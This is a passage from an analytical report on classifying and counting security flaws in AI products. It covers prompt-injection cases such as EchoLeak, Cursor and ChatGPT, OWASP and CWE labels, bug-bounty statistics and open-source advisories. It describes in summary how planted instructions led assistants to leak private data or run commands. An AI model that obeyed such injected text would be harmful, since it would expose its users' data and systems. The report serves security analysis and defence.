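| Cursor, new settings file | Rogue action | Prompt injection; excessive agency | 78, operating system command injection*; 829, functionality from an untrusted source* |
| Cursor, capital letters | Rogue action | Prompt injection; excessive agency | 178, improper handling of case sensitivity* |
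| ChatGPT, prompt in a link | Context manipulation | Prompt injection | 1427, prompt injection; 352, cross-site request forgery |
| ChatGPT, DNS lookups | Sensitive data exfiltration | Prompt injection; sensitive information disclosure | 1427, prompt injection; 514, covert channel |
| ChatGPT, shared service | Sensitive data exfiltration | Prompt injection; excessive agency | 1427, prompt injection; 653, improper isolation |

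Reddy and Gujral label each step of EchoLeak separately. They class the hidden instructions as prompt injection. They class Copilot's mixing of a stranger's email with internal files as excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model more access or freedom than it needs. They label the Teams step as server-side request forgery, which comes from OWASP's separate list for web applications. A chart with one label per case would omit two of these.

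The two analyses of EchoLeak also differ in their OWASP labels. Ravia lists categories 1, 2 and 4 and considers category 1, prompt injection, the best fit. Reddy and Gujral also use category 2, which means insecure output handling in the 2023 edition they follow but sensitive information disclosure in the 2025 edition. Ravia doesn't specify an edition, so category 2 may refer to a different weakness in each analysis.

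The official record doesn't make the flaw any easier to classify. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that Microsoft titled it an information disclosure vulnerability, described it as AI command injection, and labeled it CWE-74, the general entry for injection, instead of CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection. The record of the first Cursor flaw has "prompt injection" in its title but doesn't use CWE-1427 either, so a search for that entry would miss both flaws.

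Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database disagree about how severe EchoLeak is. Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 (critical) because it judged that the attack crossed from one security zone into another and could alter some data. The database's analysts judged that it did neither and scored it 7.5 (high).

One simpler way to sort these flaws is by whether an attack needs the model at all. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, separate flaws triggered by a language model's actions from conventional flaws in software that contains one. This puts EchoLeak in the first group and the overloaded server in the second. Bard's image flaw is harder to place because the mistake was a missing check on the server, but the attacker saw the picture only through the model's description.

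### Root cause or entry point

These cases could mean that prompt injection is the root cause and the other flaws are just the routes attackers happened to find, or that prompt injection is an entry point and the harm depends on conventional design errors.

Cursor takes the second view in its advisory, which describes the missing approval as a flaw that an attacker could chain with a "separate prompt injection vulnerability", as SecurityWeek quotes it. Abu takes the first view and calls the pattern intrinsic to AI agents. Both have an interest in their answer, since the advisory's wording limits Cursor's own mistake to one missing approval, and Aim sells protection against injection.

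The zero-click version of EchoLeak needed both the prompt injection and the Teams service. Without the injection, nothing would have put secrets into the address it used, and without the Teams service, the browser would have blocked the attack.

The fixes are more informative. In the published accounts that describe a fix, the vendor changed the software around the model. Microsoft removed more kinds of link, and OpenAI restricted which addresses ChatGPT could open, checked where requests came from and shut down a shared service. These changes don't stop the model from following a stranger's instructions, but each seems to have ended the attack it targeted. This supports the entry-point reading, as does the Gemini test, where injection still worked but an attacker could no longer use it to steal anything without the victim's help.

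But vendors may fix what is easiest. OpenAI can switch off an internal service, but nobody knows how to make a model immune to injection, so a vendor might make the same repairs even if it were convinced that injection was the root cause. Outsiders are also more likely to notice a blocked link than a change in training. In the Bard case, even the researcher who reported the flaw had to guess how it was fixed. The visible repairs therefore show that conventional controls can stop a particular attack, but not that a lack of those controls is the deeper problem.

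Events after the repairs favor the root-cause explanation. Radware got past OpenAI's first restriction on addresses within months. Cursor had to protect the same settings file again, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-61590* describes another way to get from an injection to running code, through the editor's workspace settings. Microsoft's product failed in 2025 in much the same way as Google's had in 2023.

Willison (2025) writes that researchers had already seen such attacks in a dozen products. He attributes them to a combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out, and says the mistake is to build a product that has all three.

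A hypothetical example shows why both readings have a point. Suppose an assistant follows a planted instruction half the time and has four ways to send data out. Closing one of them does nothing against an attacker who knows another. Training that cuts the success rate to 5% helps on all four routes, but an attacker who targets 1,000 users can still expect 50 successes. Closing all four stops the theft, even though the model is as easy to mislead as before. However, it is hard to be sure that there are only four. OpenAI's designers presumably didn't think of a package service as a way for customers to reach each other.

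Reddy and Gujral compare eight defenses against EchoLeak, such as separating trusted from untrusted text in the prompt, but they did not test any of them. They expect only four to stop the zero-click theft: a list of permitted addresses, a strict content security policy, a controlled channel for images, and human approval of outside content. The first three control how data can leave the system.

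Controls around the model also make a product less useful, which may be why vendors make them narrow. An assistant that ignored all outside email would have been safe from EchoLeak but much less useful. Ma and colleagues had AI coding agents repair flaws that involve a model, then tested whether each patch stopped the attack and whether the software still worked. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed only one of the two kinds of test. Human engineers may do better, but they face the same tradeoff between security and functionality.

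Ravia proposes a label between the two readings, "LLM scope violation", for cases where untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. He argues that a narrow name helps engineers design a specific defense, much as naming one type of memory error did in conventional software. The label fits EchoLeak well but fits the first Cursor flaw less well, because the attacker there wanted to run a command and didn't need private data.

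On balance, treating prompt injection as an entry point better explains how serious a given case is, because the same injection is harmless in a product with no private data and no ability to take actions, but treating it as the root cause better explains why cases keep appearing. A database could accommodate both readings by recording how the injected text entered the product separately from which control failed.

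### How common such chains are

A dozen or so publicized cases can show that a chain is possible in a real product, but not how often products contain one, because researchers don't report unsuccessful searches. Four of the cases in the table concern ChatGPT, but that doesn't show that rival products are safer, since researchers may give more attention to a product with hundreds of millions of users.

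Novel attacks are also more likely to become well known. Most of the write-ups come from security companies, several of which sell protection for AI products, and a new kind of attack with a memorable name is better advertising than another missing permission check. Three of the four flaws in Carta's account of the cloud console were ordinary software flaws. Without his account, the table would contain hardly any flaws of this kind.

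Researchers took email and chats out of Bard two years before EchoLeak, which Reddy and Gujral nevertheless call the first known case in which a prompt injection stole data from a product in real use. Ravia makes the narrower claim that EchoLeak was the first zero-click attack on a widely used AI product that neither depends on specific user behavior nor limits which data the attacker can take.

Two groups independently found the Bard flaw within weeks of each other, which suggests that it was easy to find or that skilled researchers all look in the same place when a company connects a chatbot to email. Either way, flaws of this type will be better represented in public accounts than flaws that take months to find.

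The cases also provide little evidence of how often criminals use such attacks. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak, and The Hacker News (2026) reported the same of ChatGPT's DNS flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the first Cursor flaw, but it made that assessment on the day the record appeared. An attack designed to leave no visible trace could also have gone unnoticed.

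## What rising report counts mean

Platforms such as HackerOne receive far more reports than researchers publish. The most quoted figures on AI come from HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), which covers July 2024 to June 2025. Compared with the year before, valid reports about AI rose 210%, and those of prompt injection rose 540%. The number of programs with AI in scope rose 270%, to 1,121. Payments for AI flaws rose 339%, and *AI vulnerability reports surge as hackbots reshape cyber risks* (Knowles, 2025) puts the total at more than $2.1 million.

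In a press release about the figures, HackerOne (2025) called prompt injection the fastest-growing threat in AI security. But report counts also rise when more companies ask for reports, more researchers look for the flaws, or rewards increase, and all three happened that year.

### Reports per program

The simplest correction is to divide report counts by the number of programs. Valid AI reports rose 210%, to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of programs rose 270%, to 3.7 times. Valid AI reports per program therefore fell to about 0.84 of their earlier level (3.1 ÷ 3.7). Prompt injection reports rose 540%, to 6.4 times their earlier level, which is an increase to about 1.7 times per program (6.4 ÷ 3.7). Prompt injection's share of all valid AI reports also roughly doubled (6.4 ÷ 3.1), and this calculation does not depend on the number of programs.

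The 16% fall in AI reports per program depends on several assumptions, and changing almost any of them can turn it into a rise. The calculation counts a program that added AI in June 2025 the same as one that had it all year. HackerOne's figures imply about 300 programs in the earlier year, so some 820 joined. If they joined at a steady rate through the year, they were open to AI reports for six months on average, and all 1,121 programs were open for a combined 710 years or so. If the earlier 300 had all been open for their whole year, the combined time open grew about 2.35 times, and reports per year open rose by about a third. If those 300 had also joined at a steady rate, starting from zero, the combined time grew 4.7 times and the rate fell by about a third.

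The programs also have to be comparable. Companies that added AI early probably had the most AI to test, while some later ones may have had a single support chatbot. If the 300 earlier programs received as many AI reports as before and each newer program received 78% as many, the average would fall to 0.84 of its earlier level without any product becoming safer. Existing products may also have gained AI features. In HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can't Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report*, bug bounty hunter Justin Gardner says the integration of AI into business functions has "skyrocketed" and that he thinks many of the vulnerabilities come from it. A program with five AI features instead of one should receive more reports even if each feature is more secure.

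The 1,121 programs either had AI in scope or received a valid AI report, although the press release mentions only the first condition. A company that never mentioned AI in its rules is therefore counted once it accepts one AI report. More reports raise the number of programs, so dividing reports by programs partly cancels the growth it is supposed to measure.

The 270% figure could mean growth to 2.7 times the earlier level or to 3.7 times. In the press release, HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, says that companies expanded their AI security work at "nearly three times last year's pace", which seems closer to the first reading. Knowles describes the 1,121 as new AI assets, up 73%, which may be a mistake or come from a different count.

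The table shows how the result changes with the denominator. The last row is calculated from the share of surveyed researchers who focus on AI, which rose from 9% to 19%, assuming the number of active researchers stayed the same.

| Reports divided by | Growth of the denominator | Valid AI reports | Prompt injection reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with AI in scope or a valid AI report | 3.7 times | 0.84 | 1.7 |
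| The same programs, if they grew to 2.7 times the earlier level | 2.7 times | 1.15 | 2.4 |
| Years of exposure, with the earlier programs open all year | 2.35 times | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| AI assets, as Knowles reports them | 1.73 times | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Researchers who focus on AI | 2.1 times | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Prompt injection reports grew faster than every denominator here, and would have outpaced exposure even if it had grown 4.7 times. These figures don't show whether AI reports overall became more or less common per program.

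### What the 2026 edition changes

The next edition, covering the year to June 2026, reports that valid AI reports grew 222% in two years (HackerOne, 2026). *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026) quotes Sprague as saying that the number of programs with AI assets in scope doubled over the same period. Together, these figures imply that valid AI reports per program rose to about 1.6 times their earlier level (3.22 ÷ 2), whereas the 2025 edition's figures imply a fall.

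The two program figures can't describe the same thing. If the number had grown 3.7 times in the first year but only doubled over two years, nearly half of the 1,121 programs would have had to drop AI in the second year. More likely, Sprague counted only programs that list AI in their scope. That count is the better denominator because a program doesn't enter it just by accepting an AI report.

If HackerOne counted AI reports the same way both times, they reached 3.10 times the 2024 level after one year and 3.22 times after two, so they grew only about 4% in the second year. The 2025 surge would then have been a single jump followed by a plateau. Valid reports of all kinds grew about 9% in that second year, from 84,900 to 92,194. However, HackerOne may have revised its 2024 count, and because that count was small, a revision could change the growth rates a great deal.

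Prompt injection is also missing from the fastest-growing categories that HackerOne highlights for 2026, which are system prompt leakage (up 557% in two years), misinformation (455%) and improper output handling (264%). If prompt injection reports had stayed at their 2025 level, their two-year increase would be 540%, the second largest. Either prompt injection reports fell after 2025, or HackerOne chose to highlight newer categories, or some of the reports now have a different label.

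The labels probably changed, because the two editions use different versions of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. The 2025 edition uses the older list, which had no category for system prompt leakage. A researcher who made a chatbot reveal its system prompt would probably have reported this as prompt injection or sensitive information disclosure. Once HackerOne began using the newer list, the same finding had its own category, which grew fast because it started from almost nothing. Microsoft wouldn't count most such findings as vulnerabilities.

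### Labels, money and missing counts

HackerOne's list of weakness types for reports includes the OWASP categories for language models. Some flaws, such as EchoLeak, fit more than one category. Researchers will probably file more of these borderline cases under a familiar term such as prompt injection. Of the researchers who answered HackerOne's question about AI skills, 82% were developing skills in prompt injection.

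The 2025 edition gives percentage changes for the ten categories but not report counts. Apart from prompt injection, the changes range from a fall of 5% to a rise of 233%. Assuming that each AI report has exactly one of the ten labels, and given overall growth of 210%, prompt injection could have made up anywhere from a very small share to about 80% of valid AI reports in 2025. Its share would be about 67% if reports in the other nine categories grew 50% on average, and about 32% if they grew 150%.

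HackerOne's average bounty was $1,090. At that rate, the $2.1 million paid for AI flaws would cover about 1,900 reports, or fewer than two per program. The true number could be quite different, because AI flaws may earn more than average and programs that don't pay also receive valid reports. HackerOne does publish counts for ordinary flaws, including 13,197 confirmed reports of cross-site scripting that year. AI accounted for less than 3% of the $81 million that programs spent on bounties.

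People outside HackerOne can use counts like these to check its explanations, but they can't do this with the AI percentages, such as the one for prompt injection. For example, HackerOne says that valid reports of "improper authorization" fell 9% while two related categories rose, and attributes this to more precise labels. But improper authorization fell by only about 115 reports, while the other two, improper access control and the kind of flaw that Kaur studied, rose by about 2,700 combined. Relabeled improper authorization reports therefore explain very little of the increase.

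HackerOne also attributes 65% of the increase in AI reports to security issues and 35% to AI safety issues, such as ethical misuse or poor output. The added security reports equal 137% of all AI reports from the year before, so security reports rose by at least 137%. The safety share is high given that most companies with a stated rule on jailbreaks or hallucinations exclude them. One possible reason is that HackerOne's figures cover all customer programs, and its services include AI red teaming, in which a customer pays for a test of its AI system and can ask testers to look for harmful content as well as security flaws.

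That service gives HackerOne a commercial interest in showing large increases. Its 2026 page puts the 222% increase next to the question of how much of the reader's AI "has actually been tested like an attacker would", with a link to AI red teaming. The percentage is better advertising than a table of absolute counts would be, and HackerOne doesn't need to invent anything to get it, because a new kind of product almost always produces large percentage increases from a low base.

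Higher payments probably account for some of the growth in reports. The average payment per valid AI report rose by about 42%, while the average bounty for all flaws rose 4%. HackerOne's own data show that researchers respond to money. The company examined 68 cases between 2018 and 2025 in which a program cut its bounties by at least 20%. Valid reports fell by 22% on average, and critical ones by half, from the 12 weeks before each cut to the 12 weeks after. HackerOne describes no control group, and some programs may have cut rewards when researchers were already losing interest, but the result agrees with what Wang and colleagues found when Google raised its rewards.

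Changing a program's scope also attracts submissions. According to HackerOne, programs that updated their scope in the past six months receive over four times as many submissions as programs whose last update was more than 18 months ago. Adding AI to a program is such an update, so a company may receive unusually many reports in the first months afterward.

Bugcrowd's headline figures concern flaws other than AI ones. Bugcrowd (2025) reported an 88% increase in hardware vulnerabilities and a doubling of network vulnerabilities, based on the previous year's submissions. Security Boulevard's *As Hardware, API and Network Vulnerabilities Rise, Defenders Rethink Strategies* (2025) adds that broken access control was the top category, up 36%. Azad notes in *Inside the Platform* that Bugcrowd has added an AI category to its submission taxonomy. Researchers previously had to file AI flaws under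 other headings, so the category's early growth would partly reflect people learning to use it.

Access control findings rose on both platforms. The two HackerOne categories that grew were up 18% and 29% in a year, compared with 36% at Bugcrowd. Many researchers may use both platforms, so the figures aren't fully independent, but the similar trends make it less likely that one company's labels or customers produced the increase. HackerOne's percentages for prompt injection aren't backed by data from a second platform.

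### Flaws in AI products and flaws found with AI

HackerOne's 210% increase concerns flaws in AI products. People easily confuse it with the growth in flaws that researchers find using AI tools, but most of those flaws are in ordinary software. In *3 Signals*, Jewel Timpe, HackerOne's director of triage, distinguishes reports about AI assets from reports written by AI. Someone who tricks a chatbot by planting an instruction in a document has found a flaw in an AI product, possibly without any AI help. A coding agent that finds a missing permission check in a shop's website has found an ordinary software flaw. A few reports belong in both groups, as when a researcher uses one model to generate thousands of prompts to attack another.

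Fully automated search contributed little in the period the 2025 report covers. Autonomous agents that look for flaws, which HackerOne calls "hackbots", submitted over 1,100 reports, of which 49% (about 560) were valid, according to Williams in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*. Even if all the valid ones arrived during HackerOne's five-month review of hackbots, they would have made up less than 2% of the valid reports in those months. The agents mostly found surface-level flaws, such as simple cross-site scripting. About two-thirds of surveyed researchers used AI or automation, but more for writing reports (69%) than for automated reconnaissance (32%).

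This changed in 2026, so a rise in a platform's total reports that year isn't evidence about AI products.

### Volume and validity in 2026

The security company Wordfence pays researchers for finding flaws in software for WordPress, a system for building websites, and since late November 2025 it has asked them whether they used AI. In the first full week, they said they had used it for 16% of reports. By spring 2026 the figure was about 66%, and submissions had grown 453% since October, according to Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026). Wordfence argues that researchers have no incentive to misreport because the payment is the same either way, though some may expect the people who assess reports to distrust work that involved AI.

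If 16% of October's reports involved AI, then every 100 reports that month included 84 without AI and 16 with it. For every 100 reports in October, the later volume was 553, including about 188 without AI and 365 with it. AI-assisted reports therefore account for roughly three-quarters of the growth, but reports without AI also about doubled. Either Wordfence's program was attracting more people for other reasons, or some researchers used AI and didn't mention it.

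Wordfence's figures don't show how many of the extra reports were valid. HackerOne has made the most reassuring statement on validity: in McKinsey's spring 2026 interview, *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague said reports had increased 76% in a year and the share of valid ones had held steady. She concluded that the increase reflected real vulnerabilities.

If both statements are right, valid reports also rose 76%, which is hard to reconcile with HackerOne's yearly total, which rose only 9%. Timing explains part of the difference. Lee, who runs HackerOne's operations, says in *Navigating the AI Wave* that the surge began in February 2026, so the year to June included only five months of it. But if valid reports had stayed at the previous year's monthly average through January and then risen 76%, the total would have been about 112,000. The actual total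 of 92,194 fits a rise of about 21% from February onward.

Some of the spring's reports may still have been waiting for triage at the end of June. HackerOne may also count duplicates as valid when it calculates the share of valid reports but leave them out of the total. Zorz reports that payments to researchers rose 26% in the first half of 2026, so if valid reports rose 76%, the average payment per valid report fell by more than a quarter. Sprague does expect routine findings to earn less. Until HackerOne publishes monthly counts, the claim that the share held steady is plausible but poorly supported by the company's own yearly total.

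Individual programs have fared worse. Elastic, which makes search software and runs its bounty on HackerOne, used to receive 600 to 850 reports a year. Elastic (2026) describes a huge increase in AI-generated reports in the first half of 2026 and a falling share of useful reports. Its analysts spend most of their time on reports they close as informative or not applicable.

Several programs have closed or changed their rules:

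- The open-source project curl, whose software transfers data for a great many other programs, ended its paid bounty. Splunk lists it with Superthread, which closed its program, and Winston AI, which temporarily closed its public bounty. All three had trouble reviewing automated, low-quality or very numerous submissions.
- GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty into a public and a private program in July 2026, as Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, describes.
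- Apple capped open bounty reports in August after unvalidated AI findings flooded its review queue, according to Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*.
- Google's October pause covers flaws in open-source products such as the programming language Go. Markovic reports that Google has promised an update in early 2027 and may still accept some of these flaws through its cloud program.

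Low rates of valid reports are not new. The security company Sophos has run a public program on Bugcrowd since December 2017 and has paid for 1,343 vulnerabilities out of 7,091 submissions, or 19%. Google's open-source program also left most reports unrewarded in 2025, before the pause.

HackerOne's steady average is consistent with these closures. Lee writes that the surge has affected public programs more than private ones, and programs with open-source code most of all, because several researchers run the same scanning tools on the same code and submit the same results. Suppose 30% of a platform's reports are valid and open-source programs receive 5% of all reports. If the share of valid reports in those programs fell from 30% to 10%, the platform's average would fall by only one percentage point.

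Rising report counts can overwhelm a triage team even when the share of valid reports stays the same. In *Needle problem?* (2026), Bugcrowd founder Casey Ellis estimates that useful reports and noise have both increased tenfold. A team that once rejected 80 reports to find 20 valid ones would now have to reject 800 to find 200, and a small open-source project can't hire ten times the staff to do it.

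Curl's experience also shows how quickly such evidence can go out of date. In May 2025, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained that the project had never received a valid report made with AI help (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Within months, nearly half of the reports from hackbots on HackerOne were valid. Stenberg's remark was about people who sent unchecked chatbot output to one carefully maintained project, and it would be a poor guide to what AI tools could find in 2026.

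The closures will distort later statistics. If one program confirms 40 of 100 reports and another confirms 5 of 100, their combined confirmation rate is 22.5%. When the second program closes, the rate rises to 40%, even though researchers are no more careful than before. A cap like Apple's may also raise the rate, because it gives people a reason to submit their best findings first. GitHub's private program may receive good reports that outsiders never see. Some open-source flaws will disappear from Google's figures, and others will move into its cloud total.

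### How cheap search could change the mix

In the five-factor model of a published count, automation changes the share of weaknesses that someone searches for and the chance of finding them, more for some classes of weakness than for others. A tool can check millions of lines of code for a known pattern, but only someone who knows what a refund process should allow can spot a flaw in it. When HackerOne asked researchers in 2025 which flaws AI tools were worst at finding, 58% named flaws in business logic.

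In the year to mid-2025, HackerOne's count of valid reports fell 14% for cross-site scripting and 23% for SQL injection, but rose 19% for business logic errors. Cross-site scripting and SQL injection are patterned flaws, so one would expect easier searching to raise their share of all reports. HackerOne interprets the declines as a sign that the common classes are nearly exhausted. Companies can run the same tools before they release their software, leaving fewer easy flaws for outsiders to find. Easier searching may therefore raise the count of a class at first and lower it later, and the timing will vary by company.

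Researchers also change what they look for. In HackerOne's 2026 survey of 408 researchers, 68% said that AI had pushed them toward more complex flaws with higher bounties, and 72% named business logic as their fastest-growing category. These are researchers' impressions of their own work, and the survey included only people still active on the platform. Meanwhile, HackerOne reports that source code vulnerability reports tripled in a year, as one would expect if many people were running code scanners.

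Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that monthly CVE disclosures doubled in 2026 and that half of the vulnerabilities AI discovers lead to remote code execution. AI may be especially good at finding such flaws, or people who pay for a large automated search may aim it at the software in which they expect the worst ones. To tell which, one would need to know what share of the flaws people found without AI in the same software also lead to remote code execution.

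Much of the new automated search for flaws takes place outside bounty programs. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which organizations use the company's models to search software for flaws, had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October 2026. That is more than HackerOne's customers confirmed in a year. If developers fix such flaws before bounty hunters see them, bounty data will increasingly describe the flaws that automated search missed.

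Automation can also lead researchers to find the same flaws. *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (Sprague, 2026) argues that people who use the same models share the same blind spots. Sprague runs a business that depends on human researchers, but a simple calculation supports her argument. Suppose a product has 100 flaws and five researchers each find 30 of them. If they search independently, they will find about 83 different flaws and submit about 67 duplicates. If they all run the same model and get the same results, they will find 30 flaws and submit 120 duplicates. The company receives 150 reports either way, so it would need to count unique flaws to see that it had learned much less in the second case.

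Automated testing could shift the mix of reported flaws in AI products toward either ordinary software flaws or prompt injection. Anyone can scan the code of an open-source chatbot framework, which makes ordinary flaws such as command injection easier to find. A hosted assistant has no public code to scan, but a model can write thousands of malicious emails and test them against it, which makes prompt injection easier to find. Flaws that depend on a company's own rules for its assistant, such as which customers should get a refund, will probably remain underreported in both cases.

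A few kinds of data would show whether a change came from how researchers search or from the software itself. The most useful would be answers to Wordfence's question about AI use, recorded with each flaw's class and triage result. If AI-assisted and unassisted reports to one program in the same months contained different mixes of flaws, and the overall mix changed as AI use spread, that would be fairly direct evidence that the change came from search. Researchers choose when to use AI, which could skew this comparison, so a platform could also have the same people test similar products with and without it.

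The age of the vulnerable code would also help explain a rise in reports. If most newly reported flaws in an open-source project are in code from years ago, people have become better at finding them, and the product hasn't become less secure. Developers can often look up when the code was added in the project's history. Dating a flaw in a hosted model is harder, but the company could test the same attack on an older version if it still has one.

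Duplicate reports, which most statistics discard, can also help estimate how many flaws a product has. If one team finds 40 flaws and a second team finds 30, including 12 of the first team's, then the second team found 30% of the flaws the first team found. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, there are about 100 in total. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The method assumes that the teams search independently, which they don't if they use the same AI models. If the overlap were 24 because both teams used the same tool, the estimate would fall to 50, even though the product still had 100 flaws. Platforms would therefore need to record which tools each researcher used before they could estimate how many flaws remain.

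## What public advisories show about open-source AI software

Open-source projects usually publish their flaws one at a time because users have to install the fixes themselves. Advisories in GitHub's public database have a severity rating and usually one or more CWE labels, so anyone can download the records and count the flaws by class. The code is public too, so readers can often check a label against the fix. Nobody outside Microsoft can do this with its 80 high-impact cloud and AI flaws.

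Advisories have selection effects too, and the rules of one bounty platform account for some of them.

### Huntr's part in the record

Huntr began in 2020 as a bounty platform for all kinds of open-source software and grew into the fifth-largest body assigning CVE identifiers. The security company Protect AI bought it in August 2023, and Huntr then switched its targets to AI and machine learning projects.

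Under huntr's *Participation Guidelines*, a report on an open-source project went privately to the project's maintainers. If they confirmed it, the researcher earned a bounty and the flaw could receive a CVE. If they didn't respond, huntr's staff decided within 45 days whether to confirm it. By default, the report became public 90 days after submission, though maintainers could ask for more time. On HackerOne, each program decides whether to publish a report, so a larger share of huntr's accepted reports than of HackerOne's probably became public.

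Huntr's guidelines also excluded some flaws. Huntr rejected attacks on live websites and attacks that a researcher had shown only on a version hosted by someone else. It usually classed a report as informational if it concerned a local library that loads pickle files, a Python format that can run code when opened. Such a report could still qualify if remote users could upload the files. Huntr applied a similar restriction to command injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a command that the computer runs. Counts from huntr therefore understate both unsafe pickle loading and command injection.

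Ayala and Garcia (2025), in *Poster*, collected 6,427 huntr reports. The most common weakness in AI projects was path traversal (11.3%), where a crafted file name makes a program access files outside its intended folder. Improper access control (7.6%) and denial of service (5.9%) came next. They included at most the 100 latest reports from each project, so projects with more than 100 reports are underrepresented in these percentages.

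Ayala and Garcia also found that 44.4% of the CVEs assigned to AI flaws were missing from the US National Vulnerability Database, so counts based on that database alone would be too low. About half of the AI flaws with a severity rating had no fix, compared with 0.3% of flaws in other software. They take this as a sign that AI flaws are hard to patch. But the reports on other software dated from before October 2023, so those maintainers had more time to fix the flaws.

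This source of advisories has now mostly closed. Huntr stopped taking reports on open-source software on June 30, 2026, partly to spare maintainers the work of triage, and said that any report still unprocessed after July 31 would stay private. The Apache Software Foundation's *huntr.com discontinued* describes a sharp rise in huntr reports and a collapse in their quality. Huntr's *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* announces contests in which people use prompts to attack simulated AI agents, such as a medical triage bot. These attacks are unlikely to lead to advisories because there is no package for users to update. If path traversal advisories become rarer after mid-2026, the loss of huntr's bounties may be the reason.

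### 295 GitHub advisories

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to count flaws by class. They searched GitHub's database for advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 that contained at least one of their keywords. The keywords included general terms such as "llm" and the names of companies, models and common tools. The search returned 295 advisories affecting 133 packages.

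They then read each package's documentation and found that 84 packages, with 226 advisories, exist to run or coordinate language models. Another 16, with 34 advisories, often support such software but also work without it, as some databases do. The remaining 33 packages, with 35 advisories, had little to do with language models, so about 12% of the advisories matched by the keywords were false matches. The search could also miss a flaw in an AI package if the advisory contained none of the keywords.

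The ten most frequent CWE labels in the 295 advisories were:

| Weakness | CWE | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 94 | 24 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 502 | 22 |
| Command injection, general | 77 | 22 |
| Command injection, operating system | 78 | 19 |
| Cross-site scripting | 79 | 19 |
| Path traversal | 22 | 18 |
| Inefficient text matching | 1333 | 14 |
| Resource allocation without limits | 770 | 12 |
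| Uncontrolled resource consumption | 400 | 11 |
| SQL injection | 89 | 11 |

Code injection occurs when a program runs an attacker's text as code. Deserialization rebuilds a program's data from a file, and it is unsafe when the file can make the program run an attacker's code, as a pickle file can.

Code injection leads partly because the CWE catalog splits some other weaknesses across several entries. Command injection has a general entry and a narrower one for operating system commands. Together they have 41 labels, which would put command injection well ahead unless many advisories carry both. The three entries on wasted computing resources total 37 labels.

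To see how the model was involved, Shifat and colleagues randomly sampled 100 of the 260 advisories on packages connected to language models. Two people independently assigned each advisory one or more categories from the 2025 OWASP list, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.76 before they discussed their differences.

| OWASP category | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
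| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |
| System prompt leakage | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

The supply chain label covers risks from models, data, tools and other components that a developer takes from elsewhere. Thirty-seven advisories had more than one label, and seven of these combined prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency. In such cases, an attacker's prompt changes what the model passes to a tool, the software fails to check that output, and the tool runs it as a command. The attack on Cursor's settings file worked in much the same way.

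The ten categories in the table don't cover every label. Their counts add up to 136, but 63 advisories with one label, 30 with at least two and seven with at least three would have at least 144 labels in total. The other eight or more are presumably "miscellaneous", which the annotators used when none of the ten categories fitted.

### Whether any of the weaknesses are new

Shifat and colleagues conclude that the advisories contain no evidence of a new implementation-level weakness, meaning a new kind of mistake in code. The main problem with this conclusion is that CWE labels come from a fixed list. The list has 842 entries that people may use as labels, according to *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026), and few of them concern the behavior of a model. Someone who found a new kind of flaw would probably have to give it the nearest existing label.

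Recent records suggest that a vulnerability's label can describe the resulting harm accurately without showing that the attacker had to mislead a model first. *AgentLens* (2026) lists a CVE from that year as code injection, although the attacker's payload was a set of instructions in a README, the text file that introduces a software project. It lists another as SQL injection, although the attacker supplied a coding standard (a document on how to write code) that led an AI tool to produce unsafe database queries.

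By a rough estimate, at least three-quarters of the advisories that involve prompt injection lack CWE-1427, the CWE label for it. That label is not among the ten most frequent in the GitHub counts, so it appears on at most 11 of the 295 advisories. The annotators found prompt injection in 18 of their 100 advisories, which suggests about 47 of the 260 they sampled from. The sample is small, but even if only 10% of the 260 involved prompt injection, more than half of those would lack the label.

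The results also depend on what qualifies for an advisory, which needs an affected package and version. A model's tendency to state falsehoods doesn't belong to any particular version of the code around it. It is therefore unsurprising that nobody found misinformation or system prompt leakage in the sample, even though HackerOne named both among its fastest-growing categories in 2026. HackerOne's customers can pay for reports on how a model behaves, while maintainers publish advisories about flaws that users can remove by updating. Finding no cases in a sample of 100 is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

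The supply chain count has the opposite problem, because every advisory in the sample concerns a package that other developers can install, and almost any flaw in such a package is a supply chain risk to somebody. The count of 44 therefore reflects where the sample came from more than how attackers get in. A company that wrote the same faulty code for its own chatbot would have no reason to label it a supply chain risk.

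Despite these objections, the evidence supports saying that most published flaws in this software are familiar coding mistakes. The CWE labels may leave out the model's role, but they describe real mistakes in code. If an advisory reports unsafe deserialization, the program did load a file in a dangerous way, and developers already know how to avoid that. The annotators also read the text of each advisory instead of relying on its CWE label, and they still found prompt injection in fewer than one in five. The evidence doesn't rule out new kinds of weakness, because neither the database nor its labels would be good at revealing them.

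### How often an attack needs the model

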